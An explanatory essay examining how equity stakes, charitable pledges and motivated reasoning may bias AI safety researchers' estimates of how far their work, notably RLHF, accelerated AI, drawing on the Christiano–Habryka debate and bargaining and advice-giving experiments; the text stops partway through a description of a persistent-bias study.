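# Motivated reasoning and financial stakes in AI researchers' judgments of how far they accelerated AI

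## What researchers judge about themselves, and what they have at stake

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, and many of the researchers took their jobs because they feared what such systems might do. Colleagues and critics ask them how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of their work, and sometimes they ask themselves. Several have answered in public, including Paul Christiano, who worked on language models at OpenAI, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025.

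A *self-assessment* is a researcher's own statement of the effects of their work. The *acceleration effect* is how much sooner a given level of AI capability arrives because of a person's or group's work. It equals T′ − T, where T is the date the capability actually arrives and T′ is the date it would have arrived in the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if nobody in that group had done the work. For example, if a company released a certain kind of assistant in November 2022, and without the research it would have arrived in May 2023, the effect is six months. Nobody ever observes T′, and if the capability hasn't arrived yet, nobody has observed T either.

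The size of the acceleration depends on which level of capability is meant. One piece of work might bring a useful chatbot forward by six months but a system that can do all scientific research forward by only a week, because rival laboratories would have closed the gap in the meantime. The work could also speed up the later system more than the chatbot, if the early product attracted investment that sped up everything afterwards. An estimate of "about a month" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher says which level was reached a month sooner. Many self-assessments also rely on the *replacement argument*, which holds that someone else would have done the work anyway, so doing it changed little. In the notation above, this would mean that T′ is close to T.

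The standard example of safety work that also made products better is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. A language model that has learned to continue text writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They usually fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer a to answer b is σ(r_a − r_b), where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Then they train the first model, by trial and error, to write answers that score highly.

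The safety case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was that nobody can write down everything people want from a machine, but a machine might learn it from their judgments. The same training also made the models much easier to use. A raw language model may respond to a question with more questions, because its training text contains lists of questions; after RLHF it tends to answer. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022 and which drew a great deal of money and competition into the field. Someone who helped to develop RLHF as a safety technique therefore has to judge how much of that they are responsible for, and how much longer the industry would have gone without the method if they had not worked on it.

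### Equity, and how much of it there is

A *stake* is anything a person could gain or lose depending on the answer, such as money, reputation, self-image or friendships. A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a stake could sway a judgment that others rely on, whether or not it does. A researcher who owns shares therefore has a conflict of interest from the day she receives them. This gives readers a reason to check her estimate, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is wrong.

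A researcher's largest financial stake is usually *equity*, meaning shares, or rights to shares, in their employer. It mostly comes as options (the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now) or restricted stock units (a promise of shares later). Both *vest*, meaning the employee comes to own them, after enough time in the job, commonly in steps over several years. Someone who resigns normally forfeits whatever has not vested.

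Unusually detailed figures are available for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, because it had to file a prospectus when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Options held at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price (what the holder pays for each share) of 52 cents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The shares went on sale to the public at $83. By 30 September 2026, holders of Anthropic's options had paper gains of $119 billion. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the other $46 billion or so still depended on conditions such as further service.

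Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees can be rich on paper for years with little to spend. A *buyback*, in which the company buys shares from its staff, gives them a way to sell. In May 2025 Anthropic offered one to current and former staff with at least two years' service, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion. In a larger sale in April 2026, selected shareholders, including employees, sold about $4.66 billion of stock, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

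After a listing, a *lock-up* agreement prevents shareholders from selling for a fixed period. Anthropic's non-founder staff could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day and may sell up to another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. The seven founders generally have to wait up to 365 days, with as much as 29 percent released earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. After the early windows, most employees must sell through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many of them, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee who published a self-assessment in the first weeks after the listing would therefore have been unable to sell most of her remaining equity, while its value still depended on the share price.

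Anthropic ended its first day of trading, 19 November, with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Within a week its shares had fallen 24 percent, from a first-day close of $97.17 to a low of $73.85 (both prices are from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?*, 2026). Eight days later they stood at a record $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. CNA valued the company at about $1.63 trillion at that price, less than its first-day value even though the share price was much higher. The two totals evidently count different shares, so the share price is the safer comparison. The table tracks a holding of 100,000 shares, before tax and exercise costs. Its prices up to May 2026 come from Protos' *Anthropic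 was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026).

| Date | Occasion | Price per share | 100,000 shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Funding round that set the May 2025 buyback price | $5.61 | $0.56 million | Protos |
| April 2026 | Sale by staff and other holders | $25.91 | $2.6 million | Protos |
| May 2026 | Funding round | $58.90 | $5.9 million | Protos |
| 19 November 2026 | Offer price | $83.00 | $8.3 million | CNA |
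| 19 November 2026 | First-day close | $97.17 | $9.7 million | finanzen.at |
| 25 November 2026 | Low | $73.85 | $7.4 million | CNA |
| 3 December 2026 | Record | $122.18 | $12.2 million | CNA |

At these prices, the shares that a person sold for the full $2 million in May 2025 were worth about $35 million at the first-day close.

Most individual researchers' shareholdings are unknown. The prospectus lists the founders' shares. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* gives 242.9 million for Christopher Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and 242.4 million for Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Each one-dollar rise in the share price adds more than $240 million to the value of either holding. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that the ownership table also covers a few other insiders, such as the chief financial officer and a company director.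 Anthropic disclosed only totals for the rest of its roughly 5,300 employees.

Outside firms have tried to estimate employees' holdings with models. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 non-founder employees would each hold at least $100 million after the listing, and the research firm Sacra estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity. Reuters, whose report The Business Times carried, could not verify either number. When an ordinary safety researcher publishes a self-assessment, readers cannot tell from the filing whether the researcher has $300,000 or $300 million at stake, so the researcher would have to disclose it.

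### Pledges and donation matches

Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged 80 percent of their personal equity in the company to philanthropy, which people sometimes offer as a reason to discount their financial stake. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic described these pledges in its prospectus as voluntary and revocable expressions of intent, with no legal force.

Anthropic matches the shares its employees donate, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relayed reporting by TechCrunch. The one-to-one rate applies to people whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, according to the plan's wording as quoted by Protos. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add about $53 billion, depending on the share price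 when the gifts go through.

Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's personal gain from a higher share price, but it can increase the total amount that depends on the share price. For example, an early employee with 100,000 shares might pledge half of them under the three-to-one match. If the price then rises by $10, the shares she keeps gain $500,000 and her charities gain $2 million, because they will receive her 50,000 shares and another 150,000 from the company. Without the pledge, she would have gained $1 million and the charities nothing. If she cares a great deal about the causes she funds, she may have more reason to want a high price after the pledge than before it. She still has less to gain personally, which counts in her favour if the main worry is private greed.

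Pledging to charity also gives employees influence. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that staff receive a special class of shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged, and that these shares carry votes on certain matters but no claim on the company's wealth.

A researcher's financial stake could indirectly affect her estimate of how far she accelerated AI. Anthropic's share price will hardly move if she says "six months" rather than "two weeks", but her answer could commit her to actions that would hurt her financially. If she concludes that her work brought a dangerous technology much closer, she may feel bound to resign and forfeit her unvested shares. Or she may stay and argue for slower releases, or support a law that would reduce the company's growth. A low estimate would let her avoid those choices. On the other hand, an investor might think better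 of the company after hearing that a researcher's method brought a product forward by a year.

It can be hard to tell whether a researcher's claim to have accelerated AI is a *statement against interest*, meaning one that would harm the speaker's interests if believed. A researcher who says "I sped things up by a year" may lose friends and regard among people who fear AI, but gain standing among people who want to build it.

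### What remains when the shares are gone

A researcher who sells or refuses her equity still has her name on her papers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. When such people assess how far they accelerated AI, their audience includes the community they belonged to before they had any shares.

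That circle has since split. Nolan quoted Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety. Researchers who say they accelerated AI a lot can therefore seem to be accusing colleagues who did the same work, while former friends can take a low estimate as an excuse. People who left or turned the job down also have a stake in the answer, because a large acceleration effect would vindicate them.

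The wish to think well of oneself can bias a researcher's judgment even when nobody else will hear it. Someone who took a job to make AI safer, and then has to consider whether she brought the danger nearer, may feel *cognitive dissonance*, which is discomfort at a clash between one's conduct and one's beliefs. Psychologists say people relieve it by changing the beliefs. A related idea is *self-serving bias*, the tendency to judge fairness, credit or blame in one's own favour. With RLHF, claiming more credit can mean accepting more blame, because the more important the invention was, the more it may have sped up AI development. A researcher who helped develop it can claim the credit and avoid the blame by saying that the safety benefits were large and that the products would have come anyway. Both claims could be true, but they have to be judged against the same counterfactual. If another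 laboratory would have developed RLHF three months later, its safety benefits would also have come about three months later without her.

### Four ways for the answer to be wrong

Suppose a researcher writes that her work brought some capability forward by two weeks, when the true figure is six months. Why did she underestimate it?

She may have made a *deliberate misstatement*, publishing two weeks when she believed the figure was six months. Anything that makes a lie risky or easy to expose helps against this. Examples include dated internal documents, colleagues who are free to contradict her, and legal liability of the kind that attaches to a prospectus.

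None of that does much about *motivated reasoning*, which is weighing evidence, usually without noticing, so as to reach a conclusion one wants. In this case she sincerely believes the two-week estimate. Perhaps she searched hard for rival groups that were about to make the same discovery, found one, and stopped searching. Penalties for lying and appeals to honesty won't change her estimate, because she already believes she is being honest. The remedy has to come before the judgment. She could commit to a method before she knows which answer it gives, give up the stake before she forms a view, or leave the estimate to somebody who gains nothing by it. Selling her shares afterwards may well leave her belief unchanged.

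*Selection* occurs when people who already hold a view take the job that rewards it, so that view and stake go together without one causing the other. Presumably, most people who thought a company would bring dangerous AI years closer turned down its offers, while those who thought the difference was a few weeks accepted. Employers can also select for candidates' attitudes to money. The Free Press Journal relayed an Axios report that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. If the question works as intended, it identifies people who are less influenced by money, before they own any shares.

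In a survey, shareholders might give lower estimates of acceleration than outsiders do because they already held that view before they were offered the job. Taking away their shares would then not change their estimates. This makes it hard to tell whether the shares influenced them, a difficulty that researchers who study other professions have also met. It helps to compare what people thought before the job offer with what they think now, and to ask those who declined or left. The people who joined may have been right, but it is a mistake to count the agreement of 500 employees as 500 independent judgments.

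The last possibility is *honest error*. T′ is a date in a world that never existed, so a careful person with nothing to gain could easily miss it by months in either direction. Better evidence and more estimators both help. If ten people each typically miss by a year, in unrelated directions, their average will typically miss by a little under four months, because the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people (12/√10 ≈ 3.8). Averaging does not reduce a lean that all ten share. If each also leans five months too low, so does the average, and adding a thousand people with the same lean would not change that. Polling more people inside one company therefore helps with honest error but does little about motivated reasoning or selection. Punishing every estimate that turns out wrong would be worse still, since it would punish honest researchers along with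 liars and discourage researchers from publishing numbers.

A real self-assessment can suffer from several of these at once. A single estimate is rarely enough to tell which, but many estimates might be. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, so if researchers' estimates keep missing in the direction that suits them, honest error doesn't fully explain them. Selection can produce the same bias as motivated reasoning, however, and telling the two apart requires a record of what the researchers believed before they took the job.

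## Why estimates of one's own effect are easy to bend

A researcher who wants her effect on AI progress to be small can't simply decide that it is. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed decades of psychology experiments and concluded that people who want a particular answer try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. She writes that they believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits", so when they can't build that case, they often have to accept an answer they dislike.

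Kunda argues that the bias enters while people gather material for their case. They search memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want, and don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. In one set of experiments, she and two colleagues led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. When asked for memories of their own behaviour, people recalled more that fitted the desirable trait, and recalled them sooner. Their ratings of themselves shifted too, but self-knowledge limited the shift, and known extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than known introverts did.

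The size of the bias therefore depends on the question. Kunda argued that motivation produces the bias, but that the beliefs and rules a person has available determine its size. A researcher's wishes can hardly affect her answer to "how many years did you work there?", because anyone could check it. Vaguer questions leave more room for bias. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cited a survey in which 94 percent of college professors said they did above-average work, and attributed such results largely to people defining success in ways that suit them.

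The wording of a question can matter as well. Kunda suggested that wanting an answer may do no more than make people ask whether it is true. That would be enough to bias them, because people who test an idea mostly look for instances that fit it. A researcher who asks herself "would somebody else have done this?" will think of rival groups. If she asks "what would have gone wrong without me?", she will think of the bugs she fixed and the managers she won over, although both questions are about the same quantity. Trying to be fair may not be enough. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people judged research more harshly when it contradicted their views, and telling them to be objective made no difference. The bias disappeared when the experimenters asked them how they would have judged the study if it had come out the other way.

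People can also think carefully and still be biased. In a study about a proposal to raise the drinking age, people who cared more about the issue thought harder about the arguments on both sides but were also more critical of those they disagreed with. Kunda called the study only suggestive, because the people who cared more also held more extreme views to begin with. Still, the length and detail of a self-assessment are weak evidence that it is unbiased.

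Kunda called the case for her proposed mechanism "by no means ironclad" because most of the evidence was indirect. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, judged that the core ideas still stand, but found that researchers have not settled when motivated reasoning occurs, which mental processes produce it, or how to distinguish it from other causes of biased judgment. Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect people's reading of evidence, warned in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that an accusation of motivated reasoning becomes circular if the only evidence for it is that the belief was useful to the person. The accuser has to give a plausible account of how the wish to hold the belief influenced the judgment. For an estimate of acceleration, this means examining the numbers that went into it.

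### A model of days gained

An estimate of acceleration usually combines a few quantities, whether or not the researcher writes them down. A simple version is:

days gained = L × s × (1 − r) × (1 − c)

Here L is the length of the period in days, and s is the share of that period's progress credited to the work. Four years contain 1,461 days, so if the work supplied 1 percent of the progress, the field would have been about 15 days behind without it. The variable r accounts for the replacement argument and is the share of the contribution that others would have supplied anyway. The variable c is the share of the remaining lead lost because the field would have caught up before reaching the capability in question.

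The inputs below are illustrative and don't describe any real person's work.

| Input | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of period (L) | 1,461 days | 1,461 days | none |
| Share of progress credited (s) | 0.5% | 3% | × 6 |
| Share others would have supplied (r) | 50% | 10% | × 1.8 |
| Share lost to later catch-up (c) | 50% | 0% | × 2 |
| **Days gained** | **about 2** | **about 39** | **× 21.6** |

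A researcher could defend any of these inputs to a sceptical colleague. Half a percent is plausible for one person among many, and 3 percent is not absurd for someone who helped develop a method that every large laboratory adopted. Yet the two answers differ more than twentyfold, and no single input changed the answer by more than a factor of six. Much smaller adjustments also compound. If she lowers s, (1 − r) and (1 − c) by 30 percent each, her answer falls to about a third of the original (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), though each adjustment could look reasonable on its own.

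The estimated effect is most sensitive to r, the probability that rivals would have done the work anyway, when r is high. Raising r from 10 to 15 percent lowers the estimate by about 6 percent, but raising it from 90 to 95 percent halves it. Someone who says that rivals would almost certainly have done the work could mean either 90 or 95 percent, and it is hard to imagine finding evidence to show which is right.

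### How far each input can move

A researcher can choose a period that covers only the years in which she did the research, or one that runs until the launch of the product that used it. If her share of the progress is held fixed, a longer period means more days gained, but her share should fall as more people's work enters the total. She can get the estimate wrong by taking the share from one period and the length from another.

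The share of progress that a researcher credits to herself depends on what she thinks drives it. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that if AI made researchers more productive, the main constraint on going faster would be the time experiments take to run. If computing power is the main limit on progress in general, whoever pays for the chips deserves much of the credit, and every researcher's share shrinks. But investment attracted by a new method also pays for chips, so the method's inventors could claim part of that credit back.

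In the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's impact. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano replied that a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

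Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once Habryka explained that he was counting it against total AI investment of $200–500 billion. Christiano, who put his own effect at a few days, thought that skipping ChatGPT's release would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by one to four weeks. Habryka put the delay at 8–16 weeks, partly because he thought this money went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment did. The midpoint of his range is almost five times Christiano's, although they agreed on the sum of money. On Habryka's figures, RLHF alone would account for at least 28–56 days.

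Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would make the causes of AI investment add up to far more than 100 percent. A commenter answered with the example of a company whose two founders would each have given up without the other. Each founder's effect is then the whole company, so the total is 200 percent. Later in the thread, a commenter pointed out that variances add up rather than effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

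A researcher therefore has to decide whether s is her share of a fixed total or the amount that would be missing without her. In the second case, s already excludes what others would have done, and multiplying by (1 − r) subtracts it again.

The replacement share depends on whom the estimator removes from the imagined world. Christiano thought somebody was bound to develop RLHF, and that his colleague John Schulman would have done it or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had argued that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano. The only other capabilities-focused laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which he excluded because many of the same people worked there.

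This choice can make a group's effect larger than the sum of its members' effects. Suppose 20 safety researchers each use the lower inputs from the table. Each finds an effect of about 2 days, and the 20 effects add up to 37 days. But most of the replacements each researcher had in mind may have been among the other 19. If the whole group had stayed away, outsiders might have supplied only 10 percent of its work, and the group's effect would be 1,461 × 10% × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 66 days. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), published by the AI safety company Conjecture, warned that if every safety researcher excused their own small acceleration in this way, the total would soon become large.

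Christiano and Conjecture also disagreed about catch-up. Christiano argued that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested faster once they realised their mistake, which would have made up most of the delay. Conjecture argued that progress grows exponentially at first, so a small early push can have large effects later. But exponential growth alone doesn't increase the number of days gained. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 5 percent brings every later level forward by the same 26 days, even though the gap in capability keeps widening. This is c = 0 in the model. For the lead to grow in days, the early gain has to speed up growth itself, for example by attracting investors. Then c is negative, and at −100 percent the higher estimate in the table doubles to about 79 days.

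A researcher can easily count the same fact under both replacement and catch-up. If a rival would have invented the method two years later, she might halve her estimate for replacement and then halve it again for catch-up, leaving a quarter of the original when the evidence justified only one halving.

### Whether an earlier arrival is a harm

People who agree on how many days a piece of work accelerated AI can still disagree about whether it did any harm. Conjecture held that speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reached a very different threshold by considering only the interests of people now alive. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and about 1,400 years with it, because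 it would cure disease and ageing. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97 percent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, but judging an acceleration effect requires comparing an earlier launch with a later one. When Bostrom added safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting was often better, though usually for less than ten years. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.002 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent those deaths, a day's delay saves lives on balance only when it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.002 percentage points. Nobody knows how much a day of safety research reduces that chance, so a researcher can believe that her 39 days did harm or good without contradicting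 any known fact.

The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom noted that very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction and possible future generations also matter. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for moving fast abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that existing people's interests could be one part of a more complex view.

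The harm from accelerating AI also depends on when the lost time would have occurred. Christiano argued that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was not a major harm, because few people were doing anything to reduce the risks of AI in 2018. That is reasonable if safety research grows in response to AI progress, since the lost week then comes from the early years, when little of this work was being done. But if safety research grows steadily over time regardless of AI progress, the lost week comes from the final period, when many more people would have been working on the problem.

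A researcher also has to choose which benefits to set against the harm. Christiano listed several for RLHF, including that it gave safety researchers a basic method they needed before they could work on harder problems, and that it let them test their predictions on real systems. Such benefits need the same discounts as the harm. Suppose a researcher believes that, before discounting, her work advanced safety research by 60 days and AI by 7. With r and c both at 50 percent, these become 15 days and about 2. If she discounts only the harm, she compares 60 days with about 2, and her ratio of benefit to harm is four times too high.

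Habryka recalled that some defenders of RLHF had argued that it would not speed up AI much, and also that RLHF might well not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and that doing it earlier was valuable because work on the next problem could start sooner. He conceded that the follow-up methods he had hoped for needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, which made an early start less useful.

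### Large estimates, and small ones that are right

A critic who wants a large number can choose her assumptions just as freely. She could credit RLHF with 10 percent of four years' progress, on the grounds that it was the most visible difference between ChatGPT and earlier models. She could set r at zero because no unconnected laboratory had built the same thing, and c at −100 percent because ChatGPT set off a race for investment. This gives 292 days, about 160 times the lower estimate in the table. She may also have a stake, for instance if she turned down a job at the company. Conjecture argued that people gain money and prestige by finding reasons to advance AI, so those reasons deserve extra scrutiny. But scrutinizing a low estimate does not support any particular higher one.

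A small estimate may also be correct. Christiano argued that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be small. If 10,000 people contributed equally to four years of progress, each would be responsible for 0.01 percent of it, or about three and a half hours, before subtracting anything for replacement or catch-up. The lower estimate of 0.5 percent is already 50 times that average. Contributions are presumably very unequal, and the inventors of a widely used method could be responsible for far more than that. For most people who have worked on AI, though, an honest calculation would give a small number.

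Low estimates can also follow from a general view of how technology develops. Christiano wrote that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka tends to see events as more contingent, and that they differ in this way about other technologies as well as AI. Someone who thinks inventions mostly arrive when conditions are ready for them will choose a high replacement share (r) for nearly everything. Kunda recognised that an expectation can skew the search for evidence in much the same way as a wish, so a reader can't tell from the estimate alone whether an expectation or a wish influenced it. Knowing what replacement share the researcher uses for inventions she had no part in would help.

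## Experiments that give people a stake at random

Shareholders and outsiders might disagree about acceleration only because people with different views took different jobs. An experimenter can rule this out by assigning the stake at random. If a coin toss decides who gains from a high answer and who gains from a low one, the two groups' initial opinions differ only by chance. If their answers then differ by more than chance can explain, the stake, or something that came with it, caused the difference.

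Research on lawyers shows why it is useful to assign stakes at random. Practising lawyers' predictions lean towards the side they work for, but Spamann (2024) pointed out that lawyers also choose which side to work for. A lawyer who finds injured people's claims convincing may well choose to represent them. To isolate the effect of being on a side, researchers have mostly studied students and assigned their sides.

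### One accident file, two sides

The best-known of these experiments is reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995). The economist David Autor describes its design in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Participants worked in pairs, one as the plaintiff, a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other as the defendant, the driver of the car. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from an actual Texas case, and each knew that the other had the same pages. They also knew that a Texas judge had read this material and decided what the plaintiff should get, but they did not know that the award was $30,560.

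Before negotiating, participants wrote down what they thought a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement, and then guessed the judge's award. Anyone whose guess came within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus, so participants had a reason to guess honestly.

The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. The defendant started with $10, and each $1 represented $10,000 in the case. Every five minutes both sides submitted a bid. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If they didn't, each side paid $5,000 (50 cents) in legal fees. Pairs who never settled got the judge's award and paid $2.50 each in fees, which left the plaintiff with 56 cents and the defendant with $4.44. Fees had taken half of the $10. If they had settled at the judge's figure immediately, they would have kept $3.06 and $6.94.

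Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that, in this series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute. That doesn't prove the biased guesses caused the disputes, because stubborn people might both exaggerate their case and refuse to compromise.

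The 1995 experiment dealt with this by varying when participants learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file. Others learned it just before the negotiation, after they had read the file, guessed the award and judged what was fair. Both groups therefore had a stake while bargaining, but only the first had one while reading.

Pairs who knew their roles while they read disagreed more about the award and failed to settle more often. Autor noted that when pairs learned their roles no longer seemed to matter once the analysis controlled for the gap between the two sides' perceptions. This suggests that learning the roles early made settlement less likely by changing what people believed. The researchers hypothesised that it is easier to interpret information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded in a later review,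 *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. Memory may also contribute. In a bargaining experiment that Thompson and Loewenstein reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), negotiators remembered more of the information that favoured their own side.

*Creating Convergence* gives a more exact estimate of the bias, using the same accident file with 98 MBA students whose results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. In 23 of the 49 pairs, the students first listed the weaknesses of their own case. The other 26 pairs followed the usual procedure and learned their roles before reading. In those 26, the plaintiff's guess of the award exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, about 71 percent of the actual award. This figure is rough because there were so few pairs, and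 the reported standard error is compatible with an average gap of about $14,000 to $30,000. Thirty-five percent of these 26 pairs failed to settle. Across all 49 pairs, the two guesses had differed by an average of $6,562 among those who settled and $41,800 among those who did not.

A gap like this shows that at least one side is biased, but not which. The plaintiffs could have been about $22,000 too high while the defendants were right on average, or each side could have been off by about $11,000. In the experiment, comparing the estimates with the judge's award can help settle this. There is no such award when an AI company's employees give lower estimates of acceleration than its critics do, and the critics could be further from the truth.

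Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory, and their results largely matched the original (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*). The finding is therefore less likely to be a fluke of one group of students or of how one team ran the sessions.

Babcock and colleagues reported that when they told disputants about the bias in earlier research, neither the bias nor the rate of settlement changed. The disputants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, described a study in which people investigated a case of cheating at a university, some on behalf of the university and some on behalf of the student. The experimenters had told them to be fair and objective, but their judgments still leaned towards the side they were given. A researcher who writes "I know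 I have a conflict of interest, and I have tried to correct for it" may be sincere, but these results give little reason to think the correction worked.

People can also favour themselves through the rule they choose for dividing credit. *Creating Convergence* described an experiment by Messick and Sentis (1979), who told some people that they had worked ten hours at a task while somebody else had worked seven, and told others the reverse. The person who had worked seven hours received $25. Those who had supposedly worked ten hours thought that they deserved $35.24 on average, very close to the $35.71 that pay in proportion to hours would have given them. Those who had supposedly worked seven thought that the other person deserved $30.29, about halfway between proportional pay and equal pay of $25. Both rules are reasonable, as are the competing ways of crediting a researcher with a share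 of AI progress.

The accident experiments do not isolate the effect of money. A participant who plays the plaintiff gets a financial interest, but also a side to argue for, an opponent, and half an hour to prepare and think like a plaintiff. Any of these could bias the guess. The participants were students, with little money or a few grade points at stake. Some may have realized what the experimenters hoped to find. Babcock and colleagues cited evidence that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators may have the same bias, but those people had not been assigned their roles at random.

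### Private judgments that pay for accuracy

The accident experiment paid people only $1 for a good guess, when they were about to argue over several dollars. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examined more directly whether people believe the biased things they say. It compared people's public statements, made while they were working with an interested party, to the private judgments they gave when they had clear incentives to be objective.

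Participants in the experiments were paid for accurate private judgments that the side they represented would not hear. Those judgments still leaned the same way as their public statements. Someone who was knowingly shading the truth to please that side should have stopped under those conditions. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their biased assessments, which looks more like motivated reasoning than deliberate misstatement.

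There are other possible explanations for this result. People who have just taken a position may want to stick to it in private to be consistent. The reward for accuracy may also have been too small to make people review the evidence again. But they would only need to review it if they didn't already have an honest estimate in mind, so this second explanation also implies that they weren't simply hiding what they knew.

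If the same holds at an AI company, an anonymous staff survey would be less useful than it sounds. Anonymity would free employees to report what they really think about how far they accelerated AI, but it would not correct any bias in those beliefs.

### Learning about the commission before or after

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) used timing to separate lying from self-deception in experiments where an adviser recommended one of two investments to a client and received a commission that depended on her choice. Some advisers learned about their commission before evaluating the investments. Others first evaluated the investments privately and only then learned which recommendation would pay them.

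All of the advisers knew about the commission by the time they gave their advice, so all of them had the same chance to lie for money. But those who learned about it before judging the investments were more likely to give biased advice, a difference that lying alone doesn't easily explain. Their beliefs about the investments and their own preferences between them also changed. An adviser who knows from the start which investment pays the commission can come to prefer it while she is still making up her mind, and then recommend it with a clear conscience. If she has already decided that the other investment is better, she has to go against her own judgment to earn the commission.

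Gneezy and colleagues also varied how well advisers could justify biased advice. The bias persisted when advisers had only a minimal justification, but disappeared when they had none. This fits Kunda's view that people need a justification for what they want to believe, and suggests that a weak one is enough. Researchers estimating how far they accelerated AI can easily find weak justifications, and they have no client who might later complain about the estimate.

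This experiment isolates the financial stake better than the accident case, because the advisers had no side to argue for and no opponent. But unlike people assessing their own work, the advisers were judging someone else's product, so they had no past conduct to defend.

### Bias that outlasts the payment

Chen and Gesche (2017), in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, tested whether removing a financial stake also removes the bias. They offered advisers a one-time bonus for recommending a lottery that only someone who enjoys risk should choose, to a client who knew less about the options than they did. Afterwards, with no bonus, the advisers chose a lottery for themselves and made a recommendation to a second client. The comparison group had never been offered a bonus.

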